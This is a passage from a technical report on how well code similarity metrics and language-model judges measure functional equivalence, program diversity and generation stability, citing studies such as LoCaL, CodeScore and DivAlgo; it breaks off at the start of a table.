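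The tests weren't perfectly repeatable. When different agents or models tested the same functions, the resulting functional similarity scores had Pearson correlations of 0.74 to 0.79. Some of the disagreement between a metric and the tests therefore comes from noise in the tests.

Even so, the metrics did poorly, with none having a correlation above 0.53 with functional similarity. One reason is that functional similarity was exactly 0 for 82% of the functions, while text and structure scores vary a lot even between functions that never give the same result.

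With the researchers' threshold of 0.8 for functional similarity, 89 pairs counted as equivalent. The right-hand column shows how many of them each metric found when its threshold accepted 1% of the non-equivalent pairs by mistake:

| | AUC | Equivalent pairs found |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.828 | 29% |
| Edit similarity | 0.815 | 26% |
| Longest shared piece of text | 0.814 | 26% |
| CodeBLEU, equal weights | 0.829 | 34% |
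| AST match | 0.805 | 27% |
| Data-flow match | 0.815 | 27% |
| TSED | 0.808 | 30% |
| Neural code similarity, four models | 0.806 to 0.820 | 27% to 30% |
| Best language-model judge | 0.941 | 68% |

CodeBLEU found 30 of the 89 equivalent pairs and BLEU found 26. With so few pairs, that difference could easily be due to chance, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap (24% to 45% for CodeBLEU, 20% to 40% for BLEU). AST match and data-flow match did no better than plain text comparison. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6 prompted to decide whether two functions encode the same logic, found about twice as many pairs as any metric.

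With a stricter threshold that accepted only 0.1% of the non-equivalent pairs, BLEU and CodeBLEU each found 15% of the equivalent ones. AST match found 4% and data-flow match 3%, while the judge still found 49%. The two structural scores probably did so badly because they ignore so much of the code. Either can give a wrong program a perfect score, as happens with V3, and then no threshold can exclude that program without also excluding every equivalent one.

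### Why an AUC of 0.83 can disappoint

A metric can have an AUC above 0.80 and still find only a quarter to a third of the equivalent pairs, partly because many non-equivalent pairs are easy to recognise. If a model misunderstands what a function is for and writes something unrelated, any metric will give it a low score.

Suppose 90% of the non-equivalent programs are unrelated to the reference and always score below the equivalent ones. The other 10% are close to the reference but contain a bug, and the metric does no better than chance on them. The metric's overall AUC would be 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. But someone choosing among several serious attempts at the same task would mostly be comparing close cases, where the AUC is 0.5.

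The other reason is that equivalent pairs were rare, at 2% of the total. At a false positive rate of 1%, BLEU correctly accepted 26 equivalent pairs but also wrongly accepted about 44 of the 4,421 non-equivalent ones, so only 37% of the pairs it accepted were equivalent. Even for the best judge, this share was only about 58%. AUC doesn't reflect this problem because it doesn't depend on how common equivalent pairs are.

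The metrics may have a limited use in choosing which functions to test. At a false positive rate of 10%, CodeBLEU accepts about 495 of the 4,510 pairs, including 53 of the 89 equivalent ones. A researcher who can test only a tenth of the functions would find far more equivalent pairs this way than by testing at random, but would still miss 40% of them.

### Other languages and the choice of judge

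The AUC values above 0.80 apply to the main Python set. Meeus and colleagues also tested another Python collection and four other languages, where AUC was often lower. CodeBLEU's fell to 0.73 for Go and 0.70 for Rust. This table gives the percentage of equivalent pairs found at a false positive rate of 1%:

| | BLEU | CodeBLEU | AST match | Data-flow match | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
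| Python, second set | 15.9 | 17.3 | 23.4 | 14.2 | 32.7 |
| C | 15.1 | 18.1 | 19.4 | 14.1 | 29.6 |
| Java | 27.7 | 29.9 | 29.9 | 15.0 | 40.5 |
| Go | 19.7 | 21.8 | 22.5 | 15.3 | 41.0 |
| Rust | 18.1 | 7.9 | 17.7 | 0.8 | 26.3 |

Data-flow match, the component intended to capture a program's meaning, came last in every row of the table. AST match alone found at least as many pairs as the full CodeBLEU in all five rows. The judges ran on an older open model, Llama 3.3 70B, so the figures may understate how well a judge can do.

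A flaw in the CodeBLEU software partly explains the Rust results. Its data-flow code reads only the line of a Rust function that declares the name and parameters and ignores the body, so the data-flow score is either 0 or 1, whatever the function does. With equal weights, a quarter of every Rust CodeBLEU score is nearly meaningless, and readers wouldn't see the problem in a paper that reported only the combined score.

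The judges' results also depended on the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 68% of the equivalent pairs in the main Python set when asked about logic and results, but 37% with a prompt from the TSED study, which asks for a similarity score based on grammatical structure. The lower figure is close to CodeBLEU's, so much of the judge's advantage seems to come from asking it about behaviour.

This study tested whether the generated code did the same thing as the original function, which isn't quite the same as whether it worked. The model saw the function's name and parameters but no description of its task, so it could write a good function that did something different. The low agreement between the metrics and the tests is still informative, because comparing code with a reference should be a better way to judge whether the two do the same thing than whether the code is correct.

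### Why papers still report CodeBLEU

Studies of source-code recovery now run the code more often than they score it with CodeBLEU. Kohli and colleagues reviewed 22 papers on recovery with language models, which used 53 different measures in total. Sixteen of the papers ran the recovered code, and five used CodeBLEU. One of those five, a study of Dart programs, found that CodeBLEU diverged from pass@k.

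Kohli and colleagues still include AST match and data-flow match in their evaluation because they want to measure more than behaviour. Many different source programs can compile to code that does the same thing, but a security analyst who recovers the source of a suspicious program has to read it, so it matters whether the result resembles what the original programmer wrote. Compilation usually destroys variable names, so AST match is more informative than a text comparison. They add data-flow match to check whether values move through the program as they did in the original.

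There are also practical reasons to use similarity scores. Tests may not exist, and a pass rate gives no credit to a failing program that needs only a small repair. Researchers may need CodeBLEU to compare new results with those of older papers that reported no other metric.

Researchers sometimes read a higher CodeBLEU score as evidence that code behaves better, but nothing above supports that reading. Wang and colleagues compared their translation system with specialised models such as TransCoder and reported substantially higher CodeBLEU scores but only "competitive" rates of successful execution. They interpret this as a sign that their method gives the model more complete information about the program's meaning. A simpler interpretation is that the system's translations look more like the reference solutions.

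## Code that looks alike but behaves differently, and the reverse

If correct programs tend to look more like the reference, a metric can score them higher than incorrect ones just by measuring textual similarity. To test whether a metric also reflects behaviour, researchers need pairs of programs that look alike but behave differently, and pairs that look different but behave alike. Dristi and Dwyer built a benchmark of such pairs called LoCaL, for "Looks Can Lie". The published version of their paper (2026) is also titled *LoCaL*.

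### Making misleading pairs

They started with all 164 HumanEval solutions and the 100 longest programs from each of three other collections: MBPP, APPS and PIE. PIE pairs slow programs with faster ones that do the same thing. The benchmark took four steps:

1. GPT-4 rewrote the HumanEval, MBPP and APPS solutions to run faster, for example by changing the algorithm or storing results for reuse. PIE already had faster versions.
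2. MutPy, a tool for testing Python test suites, made *mutants*, copies with one small edit that usually changes what the program does. One kind of edit deletes an arithmetic operator, and another stops a loop from running at all.
3. GPT-4 drafted the rules for valid inputs, which the researchers then checked by hand.
4. A fuzzer ran both programs in each pair on 1,000 or 2,000 inputs to measure their functional similarity.

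This produced 3,117 Python pairs:

| | Pairs | Average surface similarity | Average functional similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original and optimised version | 465 | 0.64 | 0.985 |
| Original and mutant | 2,652 | 0.92 | 0.09 |

Among the summing programs, V2 resembles an optimised version and V3 is a typical mutant. Surface similarity is the average of a character-edit score and a syntax-tree score.

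The palindrome checker from the start of this report, with "equal" in place of "not equal", is also a mutant. Its functional similarity of 0.00 is surprising, because the mutant and the original agree on many ordinary inputs. When a text has an odd number of characters, the mutant compares the middle character with itself, so it always returns false. The original also returns false for `abc` and every other odd-length text that isn't a palindrome. On random text of mixed lengths, the two functions would agree about half the time or more. A score of 0.00 therefore means the test inputs included almost no odd-length texts that aren't palindromes.

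### Scores follow appearance

Dristi and Dwyer first looked only at equivalent programs, using 1,000 pairs from PIE. A perfect measure of behaviour would give every pair the same score. They tested CodeBLEU, CrystalBLEU and two neural metrics, CodeBERTScore and CodeScore, and computed each metric's Spearman correlation with surface similarity:

| | Correlation with surface similarity |
|---|---|
| CodeBERTScore | 0.88 |
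| CodeBLEU | 0.87 |
| CrystalBLEU | 0.59 |
| CodeScore | 0.35 |

CodeBLEU correlates with surface similarity partly because both include a comparison of syntax trees. Its token scores also overlap with the character-edit score. But CodeBERTScore has an equally high correlation without using syntax trees, so the shared tree comparison can't be the whole explanation.

The lower correlations of CrystalBLEU and CodeScore with surface similarity don't necessarily mean that these metrics judge behaviour better. CrystalBLEU often returned zero because it had deleted nearly everything the two programs shared, and Dristi and Dwyer expect its correlation to be higher with fewer zeros. CodeScore's results varied a lot on unfamiliar programs, and random variation lowers a metric's correlation with everything, including surface similarity.

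### Retesting distinguishability

The main advantage claimed for CrystalBLEU was its high distinguishability, the ratio of a metric's average score on equivalent pairs to its average on non-equivalent pairs. In the original test, the non-equivalent pairs were solutions to different problems. Dristi and Dwyer repeated this test on PIE with 100 equivalent and 100 non-equivalent pairs. They then kept the equivalent pairs and replaced the non-equivalent ones with 100 pairs of a program and its mutant, using only mutants whose output differed from the original program's on every tested input. They repeated the procedure ten times with new samples.

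| | Score, equivalent | Score, different problems | Score, mutants | Distinguishability, different problems | Distinguishability, mutants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBLEU | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.97 | 2.97 | 0.51 |
| CrystalBLEU | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 8.60 | 0.40 |
| CodeBERTScore | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 1.25 | 0.90 |
| CodeScore | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 1.33 | 0.60 |

When each non-equivalent pair is a program and its mutant (a copy with a small change), every metric gives these pairs a higher average score than the equivalent ones. CrystalBLEU has the best ratio between the two averages when the non-equivalent pairs are solutions to different problems, but the worst with mutants. Solutions to different problems share little apart from routine syntax, which CrystalBLEU deletes. A mutant also shares the original's variable names and distinctive expressions, so deleting the routine syntax doesn't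 help.

CodeBERTScore's ratio falls the least, but it isn't better at detecting mutants. It gives even solutions to different problems an average score of 0.71, so its scores fall in a narrow range and their ratio is always close to 1.

The reversal is unsurprising for the token metrics, because changing one token in a long program barely changes their scores. The experiment shows that the neural metrics have the same problem.

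### How large the errors are

Dristi and Dwyer also treated each score as a prediction of functional similarity and calculated the *mean absolute error*, the average distance between the score and the similarity. For comparison, they also ran their fuzzer on 854 pairs from CodeScore's test data, each a reference and a model-written program for the same task. The ShareCode pairs in the last row are Java programs labelled only as equivalent or not.

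| | CodeBLEU | CrystalBLEU | CodeBERTScore | CodeScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written programs | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| LoCaL, all pairs | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| LoCaL, optimised versions | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| LoCaL, mutants | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| ShareCode, Java | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.46 | – |

These errors are very large. A metric that always returned 0.5 would be off by at most 0.5, so it would do better than all four on LoCaL.

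The overall figures mostly reflect the mutants, which make up 85% of the pairs. A metric that gave every pair 0 would have an error of only about 0.23 on LoCaL, although it would be wrong about nearly every optimised version. If mutants and optimised versions counted equally, the errors would be 0.75 for CodeBLEU, 0.79 for CrystalBLEU, 0.53 for CodeBERTScore and 0.60 for CodeScore. CodeBERTScore would have the lowest error, but only because it gives nearly every pair a high score, which is right for the optimised versions.

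Mean absolute error is also a harsh test for CodeBLEU, which wasn't designed to predict the share of inputs on which two programs agree. A CodeBLEU of 0.5 doesn't mean half the outputs should match. Comparing averages, as in the distinguishability test, is fairer because it doesn't require the two scales to match.

### How common are such programs?

LoCaL includes misleading pairs by design, so its error figures apply to ordinary model output only if models often produce such programs. Dristi and Dwyer counted a pair as similar in form but different in meaning if its surface similarity was at least 0.90 and its functional similarity at most 0.10. About 60% of LoCaL's mutants met this definition, but none of the 854 model-written programs did. The true rate for model-written programs like these is therefore probably below 0.4%.

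Programs that looked different but behaved alike were more common. Of the 854 programs, 59 (6.9%) had a surface similarity of at most 0.65 and a functional similarity of at least 0.90. So for these models, a metric was much more likely to underrate a correct program than to overrate an incorrect one that looked similar, as a mutant does.

There are two reasons not to generalise from this. First, the programs came from early models such as CodeGen, InCoder and Codex, and very few were correct. In the test data that Dristi and Dwyer sampled, the models solved 7.6% of the MBPP tasks and 0.1% of the APPS tasks on the first attempt (Dong, Ding and colleagues, 2023, *CodeScore*). Models this weak seldom get close enough to the reference to make only one small mistake. Second, the definition excludes subtle bugs. A near copy that fails on only 5% of inputs has a functional similarity of 0.95, so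 it doesn't count, although it may well fail its tests.

The rate also depends on the model's task. In the memorisation study by Meeus and colleagues, two thirds of the near copies that BLEU flagged behaved differently from the original. When a model repairs or improves an existing program, most of its output will be near copies, and many of the small edits are meant to change what the program does. LoCaL's mutants are a better guide to these edited programs than to programs written from scratch.

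### Mutants against real model output

Fedrushkov, Kovalchuk and Aliev (2026), in *Natural language processing metrics efficiency for evaluating a generated code*, compared mutants directly with programs that models had written. They took reference solutions from HumanEval in four languages and from CoderEval, a benchmark based on real projects, in two. A tool called Universalmutator made the mutants, and two fairly small models wrote their own solutions. These are the results for HumanEval in Python:

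| | BLEU | CodeBLEU | CodeBERTScore | Passed the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen 2B | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.71 | 14.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 34.8% |
| Mutated reference solutions | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 3.7% |

The mutants have by far the highest scores and the lowest pass rate, so ranking these three sources by CodeBLEU would put the one that almost never works at the top. In the other languages, between 8% and 12% of the mutants passed, either because the edit was harmless or because the tests missed the error.

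One mutant of a Java method has an extra `break` after the final return statement, so it doesn't compile. Its CodeBERTScore is 0.98 and its CodeBLEU is 0.68. The paper reports a BLEU of 1.00, which can't be right for the program as printed, because the extra tokens should lower the score.

The paper's results don't support the claim in its abstract that code-specific and neural metrics correlate better with passing tests than text metrics do. The overall correlations are −0.027 for BLEU, −0.017 for CodeBLEU and 0.004 for CodeBERTScore, all too close to zero to be useful. The highest is 0.023, for exact match.

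Even these correlations probably reflect the mix of programs more than the metrics. BLEU's correlation is −0.169 for HumanEval in Python, where the mutants passed less often than the models' programs, and 0.149 for CoderEval in Java, where the mutants passed more often. If the calculation pooled the two groups, one would expect this change in sign, because the mutants always have the higher scores.

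Fedrushkov and colleagues also estimated how likely the models were to write the mutated token themselves. This would be a good way to measure how realistic mutants are, but the numbers look wrong. For HumanEval in Python, they report that Llama 3 gave the correct token an average probability of 0.16% and the mutated token 0.26%, at the sampling setting that leaves its probabilities unchanged. A model that unlikely to write the correct token could hardly have solved a third of the problems.

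### CodeBERTScore: matching tokens by context

Neural metrics might avoid the problem, since a network that has read a lot of code could learn which differences matter. Zhou and colleagues built CodeBERTScore on CodeBERT, a network trained to fill in missing tokens in code. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the token and its context. Two different names with the same role can therefore have similar vectors. CodeBERTScore processes the candidate and the reference separately, each with the task description in front if there is one, and then compares every candidate token with every reference token. Precision P is the average similarity between each candidate token and its best match in the reference, and recall R is the same average in the other direction:

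$$P=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\max_{r\in R^*}\cos(c,r)\qquad R=\frac{1}{|R^*|}\sum_{r\in R^*}\max_{c\in C}\cos(c,r)$$

C and R* are the vectors of the candidate and the reference, excluding the vectors for the task description and punctuation. The final score combines precision P and recall R, either equally or with more weight on recall.

CodeBERTScore agreed with programmers' ratings of short Python snippets better than the older metrics did, with a Kendall correlation of 0.517, against 0.470 for ChrF and 0.350 for CodeBLEU. Its advantage in predicting test results was much smaller, with an average correlation across four languages of 0.405, against 0.400 for METEOR, which matches words, and 0.325 for CodeBLEU.

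Mutants score so high because a small edit leaves almost every token with a nearly perfect match, and the one changed token barely lowers the average. The metric ignores every symbol except arithmetic operators, so by that description it would drop both `!=` and `==` in the palindrome example. The edit could then affect the score only by slightly changing the vectors of the tokens around it. V3's minus sign does count, but it is only one token in the average.

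*Can Code Evaluation Metrics Detect Code Plagiarism?* (2026) describes similar findings by Nikiema and colleagues, who altered programs in controlled ways. Metrics that compare vectors from networks such as CodeBERT had trouble when a small edit changed what the program did.

### CodeScore: predicting test results

CodeScore tries to assess behaviour more directly. Dong and colleagues illustrate the need for it with a bubble sort. Replacing `>` with `=` in its comparison makes the program invalid, but it still scores 0.961 on BLEU and 0.884 on CodeBLEU. A correct version with different names and an early exit scores only 0.204 and 0.265.

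To train CodeScore, they collected more than 20 model-written programs per task on average and ran each on about 100 or more tests. The network reads a program together with the reference, the task description or both, and predicts the share of tests that the program passes. It also predicts whether the program runs at all, which separates programs that crash from those that run but give only wrong answers. Training minimises

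$$\left(\text{predicted pass share}-\text{actual pass share}\right)^2-\log p$$

where p is the probability that the network gave to the correct answer about whether the program runs. Running the tests is necessary only for training, so scoring a new program is quick. Dong and colleagues report correlations with functional correctness up to 0.59 higher than those of other metrics.

On LoCaL, however, CodeScore's error rose from 0.08 to 0.75, the largest increase of the four metrics. The likely reason is its training data. If the training programs resemble the 854 test programs, almost none of them both look like the reference and behave completely differently from it. The network could then learn that a near copy of a correct program is correct, a rule that works well on such programs but fails on mutants.

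Dristi and Dwyer tried to fix this by retraining CodeScore with LoCaL pairs. They kept the training set at 2,026 examples and replaced a growing share of the originals. For testing, they held back all the pairs from PIE. The table shows the mean absolute errors, averaged over five training runs:

| Share of LoCaL pairs in training | 0% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out LoCaL pairs | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
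| Ordinary model-written programs | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.48 |

Replacing a tenth of the training data halves the error on LoCaL, and training only on LoCaL reduces it by about 85%. But the network may have learned how the benchmark was made. In LoCaL, a program that is nearly identical to the original is usually a mutant and behaves differently, while a heavily rewritten one is an optimised version and behaves the same. A network could therefore score well by giving *lower* scores to programs that look more alike. Testing on PIE wouldn't reveal this, because its pairs follow the same pattern.

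The second row is also inconclusive. Dristi and Dwyer point out that performance on ordinary programs stays about the same, but it is poor throughout. The published CodeScore, which had far more training data, had an error of 0.08 on such programs, and always answering 0.5 would give an error of at most 0.50. A better test would add small, harmless edits, such as writing `s = x + s` for `s = s + x`. A network that had only learned to spot near copies would give these a low score.

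### MATCH: comparing the program with its task

Ghoummaid, Tchuiev and colleagues (2025), in *MATCH*, leave out the reference program. One network turns the task description into a vector and another does the same for the code. A further layer maps both into a shared space, where the score f is the cosine of the angle between them, from −1 to 1. Training moves descriptions closer to programs that pass and further from programs that fail, a method called *contrastive learning*. For each example, it minimises

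$$\begin{cases}1-f & \text{if the program is correct}\\ \max(0,\,f-m) & \text{if it is incorrect}\end{cases}$$

where m is a chosen margin. An incorrect program adds nothing to the total once its score is below m.

On HumanEval, the best version of MATCH had a Kendall correlation with test results of 0.668 in Python and 0.673 in Java, compared with 0.464 and 0.547 for CodeBERTScore. ICE-Score, which uses a language model to grade the code, did better than this version in JavaScript (0.540 against 0.439) and slightly better in C++ (0.509 against 0.494). On a set of MBPP programs, MATCH reached 0.374, compared with 0.341 for a version of CodeScore that also uses only the task description and the program, and 0.150 for CodeBLEU.

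MATCH had an advantage over the metrics that need no training, because it learned from HumanEval programs labelled with their test results. Ghoummaid and colleagues tested it on programs it hadn't seen, using five random splits of the data. If answers to the same problem were in both the training and test sets, MATCH could do well partly by learning which problems the code-writing model usually solves. Ghoummaid and colleagues say it is uncertain how well MATCH would work on entirely new kinds of task.

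MATCH is unlikely to be good at catching mutants. Ghoummaid and colleagues say it tends to give high scores to code with minor typos, which they consider desirable in a tool for programmers, who can easily fix them. But V3 is wrong because of a single character. The researchers recommend adding unit tests or compilation checks for production code. MATCH also scores a program against a description, so it doesn't directly measure how similar two programs are.

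### Language models as judges

Researchers can ask a large language model directly whether a program is correct. In the study by Meeus and colleagues, such judges found more equivalent pairs than any metric did. But Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) found in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* that superficial features can influence these judges too. The study used 200 beginner-level contest problems in each of five languages, with one correct and one incorrect human solution per problem. After removing all comments, the researchers made six kinds of change that don't affect what a program does, and asked six models to judge the results from the task description and the code alone.

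The table gives the percentage of correct judgments for Python:

| Change to the program | GPT-4o, correct programs | GPT-4o, incorrect programs | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, correct programs | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, incorrect programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7 | 63.1 | 64.2 | 80.7 |
| Comment: "correct code" | 92.2 | 51.0 | 82.8 | 65.3 |
| Comment suggesting an expert author | 84.6 | 60.8 | 63.2 | 81.3 |
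| Comment suggesting a beginner | 79.6 | 71.0 | 53.2 | 86.8 |
| Comments that misdescribe the task | 60.5 | 82.5 | 48.7 | 85.5 |
| Random 24-letter variable names | 87.3 | 55.4 | 73.0 | 69.0 |
| One unused function added | 77.7 | 67.2 | 60.7 | 80.2 |

A comment reading "correct code" makes both judges accept more programs, including wrong ones. Comments that misdescribe the task make them accept fewer, and in Java these comments reduced GPT-4o's accuracy on correct programs by 26.7 percentage points. Larger models weren't consistently more resistant.

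Random names lower a program's BLEU score, but they made both judges in the table more likely to call the program correct, whether or not it was. Names of two or more random letters had the same effect on another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and longer names had a stronger effect. Unused code can also help an incorrect program pass. Adding eight functions that nothing calls reduced Gemini's accuracy on incorrect Python programs from 63.5% to 46.7%.

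Most of these changes make a judge more lenient or stricter without making it much worse at telling correct programs from incorrect ones. With both kinds weighted equally, GPT-4o's accuracy in the table stays between 71% and 75% under every change. The bias would therefore matter less if every program had the same kind of comments and names. It matters more when the programs come from different models, because one model might add confident comments while another writes none.

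Deleting comments before judging would remove four of the six influences. Moon and colleagues instead had Gemini write test cases as part of its judgment. This roughly halved the average effect of the changes on incorrect programs, from 8.4 to 4.1 percentage points, but reduced it only from 5.2 to 4.2 for correct ones. Accuracy on the unchanged programs also fell, from 71.6% to 66.8%.

All the judges in this study date from 2024 or early 2025, and today's models are much stronger, so the percentages are probably out of date. The judges also had no reference program to compare with, and Moon and colleagues leave open whether one would make these biases weaker or stronger.

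## Measuring how much variants differ from each other

Similarity scores are poor evidence that a program works, but people also compare programs for other reasons. A researcher with fifty programs that all pass their tests may want to know how many different ideas they contain. Others may want to know whether a model writes much the same program each time, whether an automated search has found a new algorithm, or whether a student has disguised a copied program. These comparisons all measure how much programs differ from each other, without treating one as the correct answer that the others should match.

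### Comparing variants without a reference

CodeBLEU still requires someone to call one program the reference, and that choice can change the score a lot. These are the scores for R and V2 with equal weights:

| Candidate | Reference | BLEU | Keyword-weighted | AST match | Data-flow match | CodeBLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2 | R | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| R | V2 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.14 | 1 | 0.47 |

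Data-flow match changes most, because R contains both of V2's entries but V2 contains only two of R's nine. Comparing several variants fairly therefore means scoring every pair both ways and averaging the two results. For 20 programs, this takes 380 scores instead of 190. Any large gap between a pair's two scores is worth checking before averaging, since it can mean that one program contains most of the other.

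A low score may also mean either new names or a new algorithm. Against R, V1 has a BLEU of 0.10 and V2 has 0.20, so by BLEU the renamed copy differs more from R than the version without a loop does. AST match is 1 for V1 and 0.08 for V2. It helps to report the two scores separately, because a low BLEU with a high AST match suggests renaming, while two low scores suggest a change of structure. Even a change of structure needn't be a new algorithm, since writing `s += x` in R lowers AST match to 0.33.

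Token overlap can also rate two model-written programs that use the same method as less similar than two that use different methods. *Beyond Pass@k* (Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two pairs of answers to the task of finding the largest number in a list of mixed types. The answers in the first pair use the same method with different variable names, and their single-token overlap is 0.45. In the second pair, one function loops through the list and the other collects the numbers first, but the overlap is higher, at 0.56. JPlag, a plagiarism detector that largely ignores names and layout, scores the first pair 1.00 and the second 0.68, which is the more sensible order.

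### Averages and clusters

The usual way to summarise a set of variants is to average the similarity of all pairs, but this average doesn't show how the programs group together. Suppose that two programs score 1 if they use the same algorithm and 0 if they don't. Six programs could then form two groups of three, or one group of four plus two programs that each use a different algorithm. In either case, six of the 15 pairs match and the average is 0.4, although the first set has two algorithms and the second has three.

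Lee, Chon and colleagues (2025), in *How Diversely Can Language Models Solve Problems*, count the groups instead. A language model compares programs two at a time and decides whether they use similar logic. The procedure picks a program, puts every program that the judge considers similar into its group, and repeats this with the programs that remain. If N programs form groups of sizes s₁, s₂ and so on, the expected number of algorithms among K randomly chosen programs is

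$$\text{DA@}K=\sum_{m}\left(1-\binom{N-s_m}{K}\Big/\binom{N}{K}\right)$$

This is the reasoning behind pass@k, applied to each group. For K = 3, the two sets above get 1.9 and 2.0. Lee and colleagues also compute an "effective number of algorithms", where pₘ is the share of programs in group m:

$$\mathrm{EA}=\exp\left(-\sum_{m}p_m\ln p_m\right)$$

EA is lower when most programs belong to one group. The *Vendi score* uses pairwise similarities instead of groups. It puts them into a matrix, divides the matrix by the number of programs, and uses the eigenvalues of the result in place of the shares pₘ. If the groups are perfectly distinct, the two measures agree.

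| Six programs | Average similarity | Effective number (Vendi) |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups of three | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| One group of four, two on their own | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Every pair has a similarity of 0.4 | 0.4 | 4.5 |

The Vendi score can overstate how much programs differ. In the last row, it would still be 4.5 if all six programs used the same algorithm and the similarity score was low only because they used different names.

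### How diverse are a model's samples?

Lee and colleagues compared correct programs from models with human solutions to the same contest problems. Among 25 correct solutions to an easy AtCoder problem, people used about three algorithms on average and the models about two. GPT-4o solved more of these problems than DeepSeek Coder 33B but had a lower EA, 1.22 against 1.55. The human solutions had an EA of 2.08. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current models.

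The counts depend on the accuracy of the judge, Llama 3.1 8B. In one example, one program computes the number of possible passwords as N³ and another lists every password and counts them. The judge labeled them similar because both count combinations. Graduate students accepted 91% of the judge's decisions on pairs with an edit distance of at most 100, but only 72% above 500. Their agreement with each other also fell, from a Cohen's kappa of 0.58 for medium distances to 0.25 for large ones. They disagreed, for example, on whether breadth-first and depth-first search are the same logic, so there may be no single correct count to compare the judge's with.

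In *DivAlgo*, Jangra and Muresan (2026) tested 24 newer models on 1,000 contest problems, with 50 samples per problem. They trained a neural network to imitate language-model judges' ratings of C++ program pairs, then used the network's similarity scores to compute Vendi scores for the correct programs. The most diverse model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 4.84, compared with 14.27 for human solutions. Telling a model to write something different from its previous solutions raised diversity much more than increasing the sampling temperature, which controls how random its choices are. With this instruction, Gemma 4 31B reached 70.5% of the human score on 412 problems that had at least 25 correct solutions each from the model and from humans. Mixing samples from all 24 models raised diversity less than the instruction did.

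The Vendi score of 14.27 is not a count of algorithms, because the human sets contained about 26 programs on average, and 26 programs with a similarity of 0.36 between every pair would score about 14. The network's output also matched the judgments of a six-person panel only moderately, with an AUC of 0.73. The comparison favours people, because Jangra and Muresan kept only problems for which judges had found a pair of human solutions with different algorithms. The large gap at equal sample sizes is still good evidence that the models' programs were more alike than the human ones.

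Diversity can also be a training target. Le Bronnec and colleagues found that when they rewarded a model only for passing tests, JPlag diversity (1 minus the average similarity) fell for 57% of the prompts they compared. When they added a reward for diversity, Qwen3-8B reached a pass@10 of 98.5% and a diversity of 0.93 on MBPP, compared with 88.0% and 0.31 when rewarded only for passing tests. Rewarding diversity alone made another model's programs more varied but left it unable to solve the problems.

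Much of the gain in diversity may come from writing the same few algorithms in different ways. Many MBPP tasks are so simple that they have only a few sensible solutions, and Le Bronnec and colleagues warn that programs with the same algorithm can have a low JPlag similarity. A diversity of 0.93 therefore doesn't mean that nearly every program had a new algorithm.

### Stability across repeated runs

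Some users want the opposite of diversity, a model that gives much the same answer each time. Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring LLM Code Generation Stability via Structural Entropy*, gave each prompt to a model five times and compared the ten resulting pairs of programs. The method works as follows:

1. Parse each program into a syntax tree.
2. For every node, record its type and the types of its children, down to a fixed depth.
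3. Count how often each small subtree occurs and turn the counts into shares.
4. Compare the two lists of shares, P and Q, and average the scores over all ten pairs.

For the main comparison, M is the average of P and Q, and H is the entropy of a list of shares in bits, which is higher when the shares are spread more evenly. The similarity is

$$S(P,Q)=1-\left[H(M)-\frac{H(P)+H(Q)}{2}\right]$$

The part in brackets is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*. It is 0 if the lists are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common, and swapping the programs doesn't change it. With the trees shown earlier and a depth of one level, R and V2 get 0.57. AST match gives them 0.08 or 0.14 because it requires whole subtrees to match.

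A second version of the measure also records the source text of the leaves, so names and numbers count. These are the average scores for Python tasks:

| | BLEU | CodeBLEU | TSED | Subtrees, types only | Subtrees, with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.428 | 0.669 | 0.785 | 0.940 | 0.898 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.596 | 0.716 | 0.765 | 0.947 | 0.913 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 0.614 | 0.715 | 0.764 | 0.951 | 0.918 |

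All three models look very stable on the subtree scores, which differ by at most 0.02 between models. But even unrelated programs share many small subtrees, so these scores rarely get close to 0, and a score of 0.94 is weaker evidence of stability than it seems. The ranking of the models also depends on the metric. Llama is the least stable of the three by every measure except TSED, the score based on tree edit distance, by which it is the most stable. No human ratings were available to show which ranking is right. On database queries, Llama was the least stable by TSED as well as by the other scores.

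Song and colleagues also propose a directed score, H(Q) divided by the cross-entropy of P relative to Q. It is meant to show how well one program's subtrees account for the other's, so swapping the programs can change it. The symmetric score is safer because the directed score can exceed 1, and can equal 1 even when P and Q differ, although the paper says neither is possible. For example, if Q has shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 and P consists entirely of the first subtree, the score is 1.5. If Q divides its shares equally, every P with the same subtrees scores 1.

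Neither score measures correctness. A model that writes the same wrong program five times is perfectly stable.

### Novelty in algorithm search

An automated search can waste its budget on hundreds of versions of the same algorithm. Zhang and Lu (2026), in *Rethinking Code Similarity for Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs*, wanted a measure that recognises a new algorithm whatever its code looks like. They first collected 30 pairs of Python programs in which text, results and the steps taken to reach them don't all agree. They divided the pairs into four types, unrelated to the four types of clone:

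| | Pairs | Text | Steps | Results | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 3 | similar | different | same | matrix multiplication with its loops in a different order |
| Type 2 | 3 | similar | different | different | going to the nearest or the farthest city |
| Type 3 | 6 | different | same | same | bubble sort with a loop or with recursion |
| Type 4 | 18 | different | different | same | quicksort and bubble sort |

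A measure of algorithmic similarity should score Type 3 high and the rest lower. These are the average scores, with BehaveSim, their own measure, in the last column:

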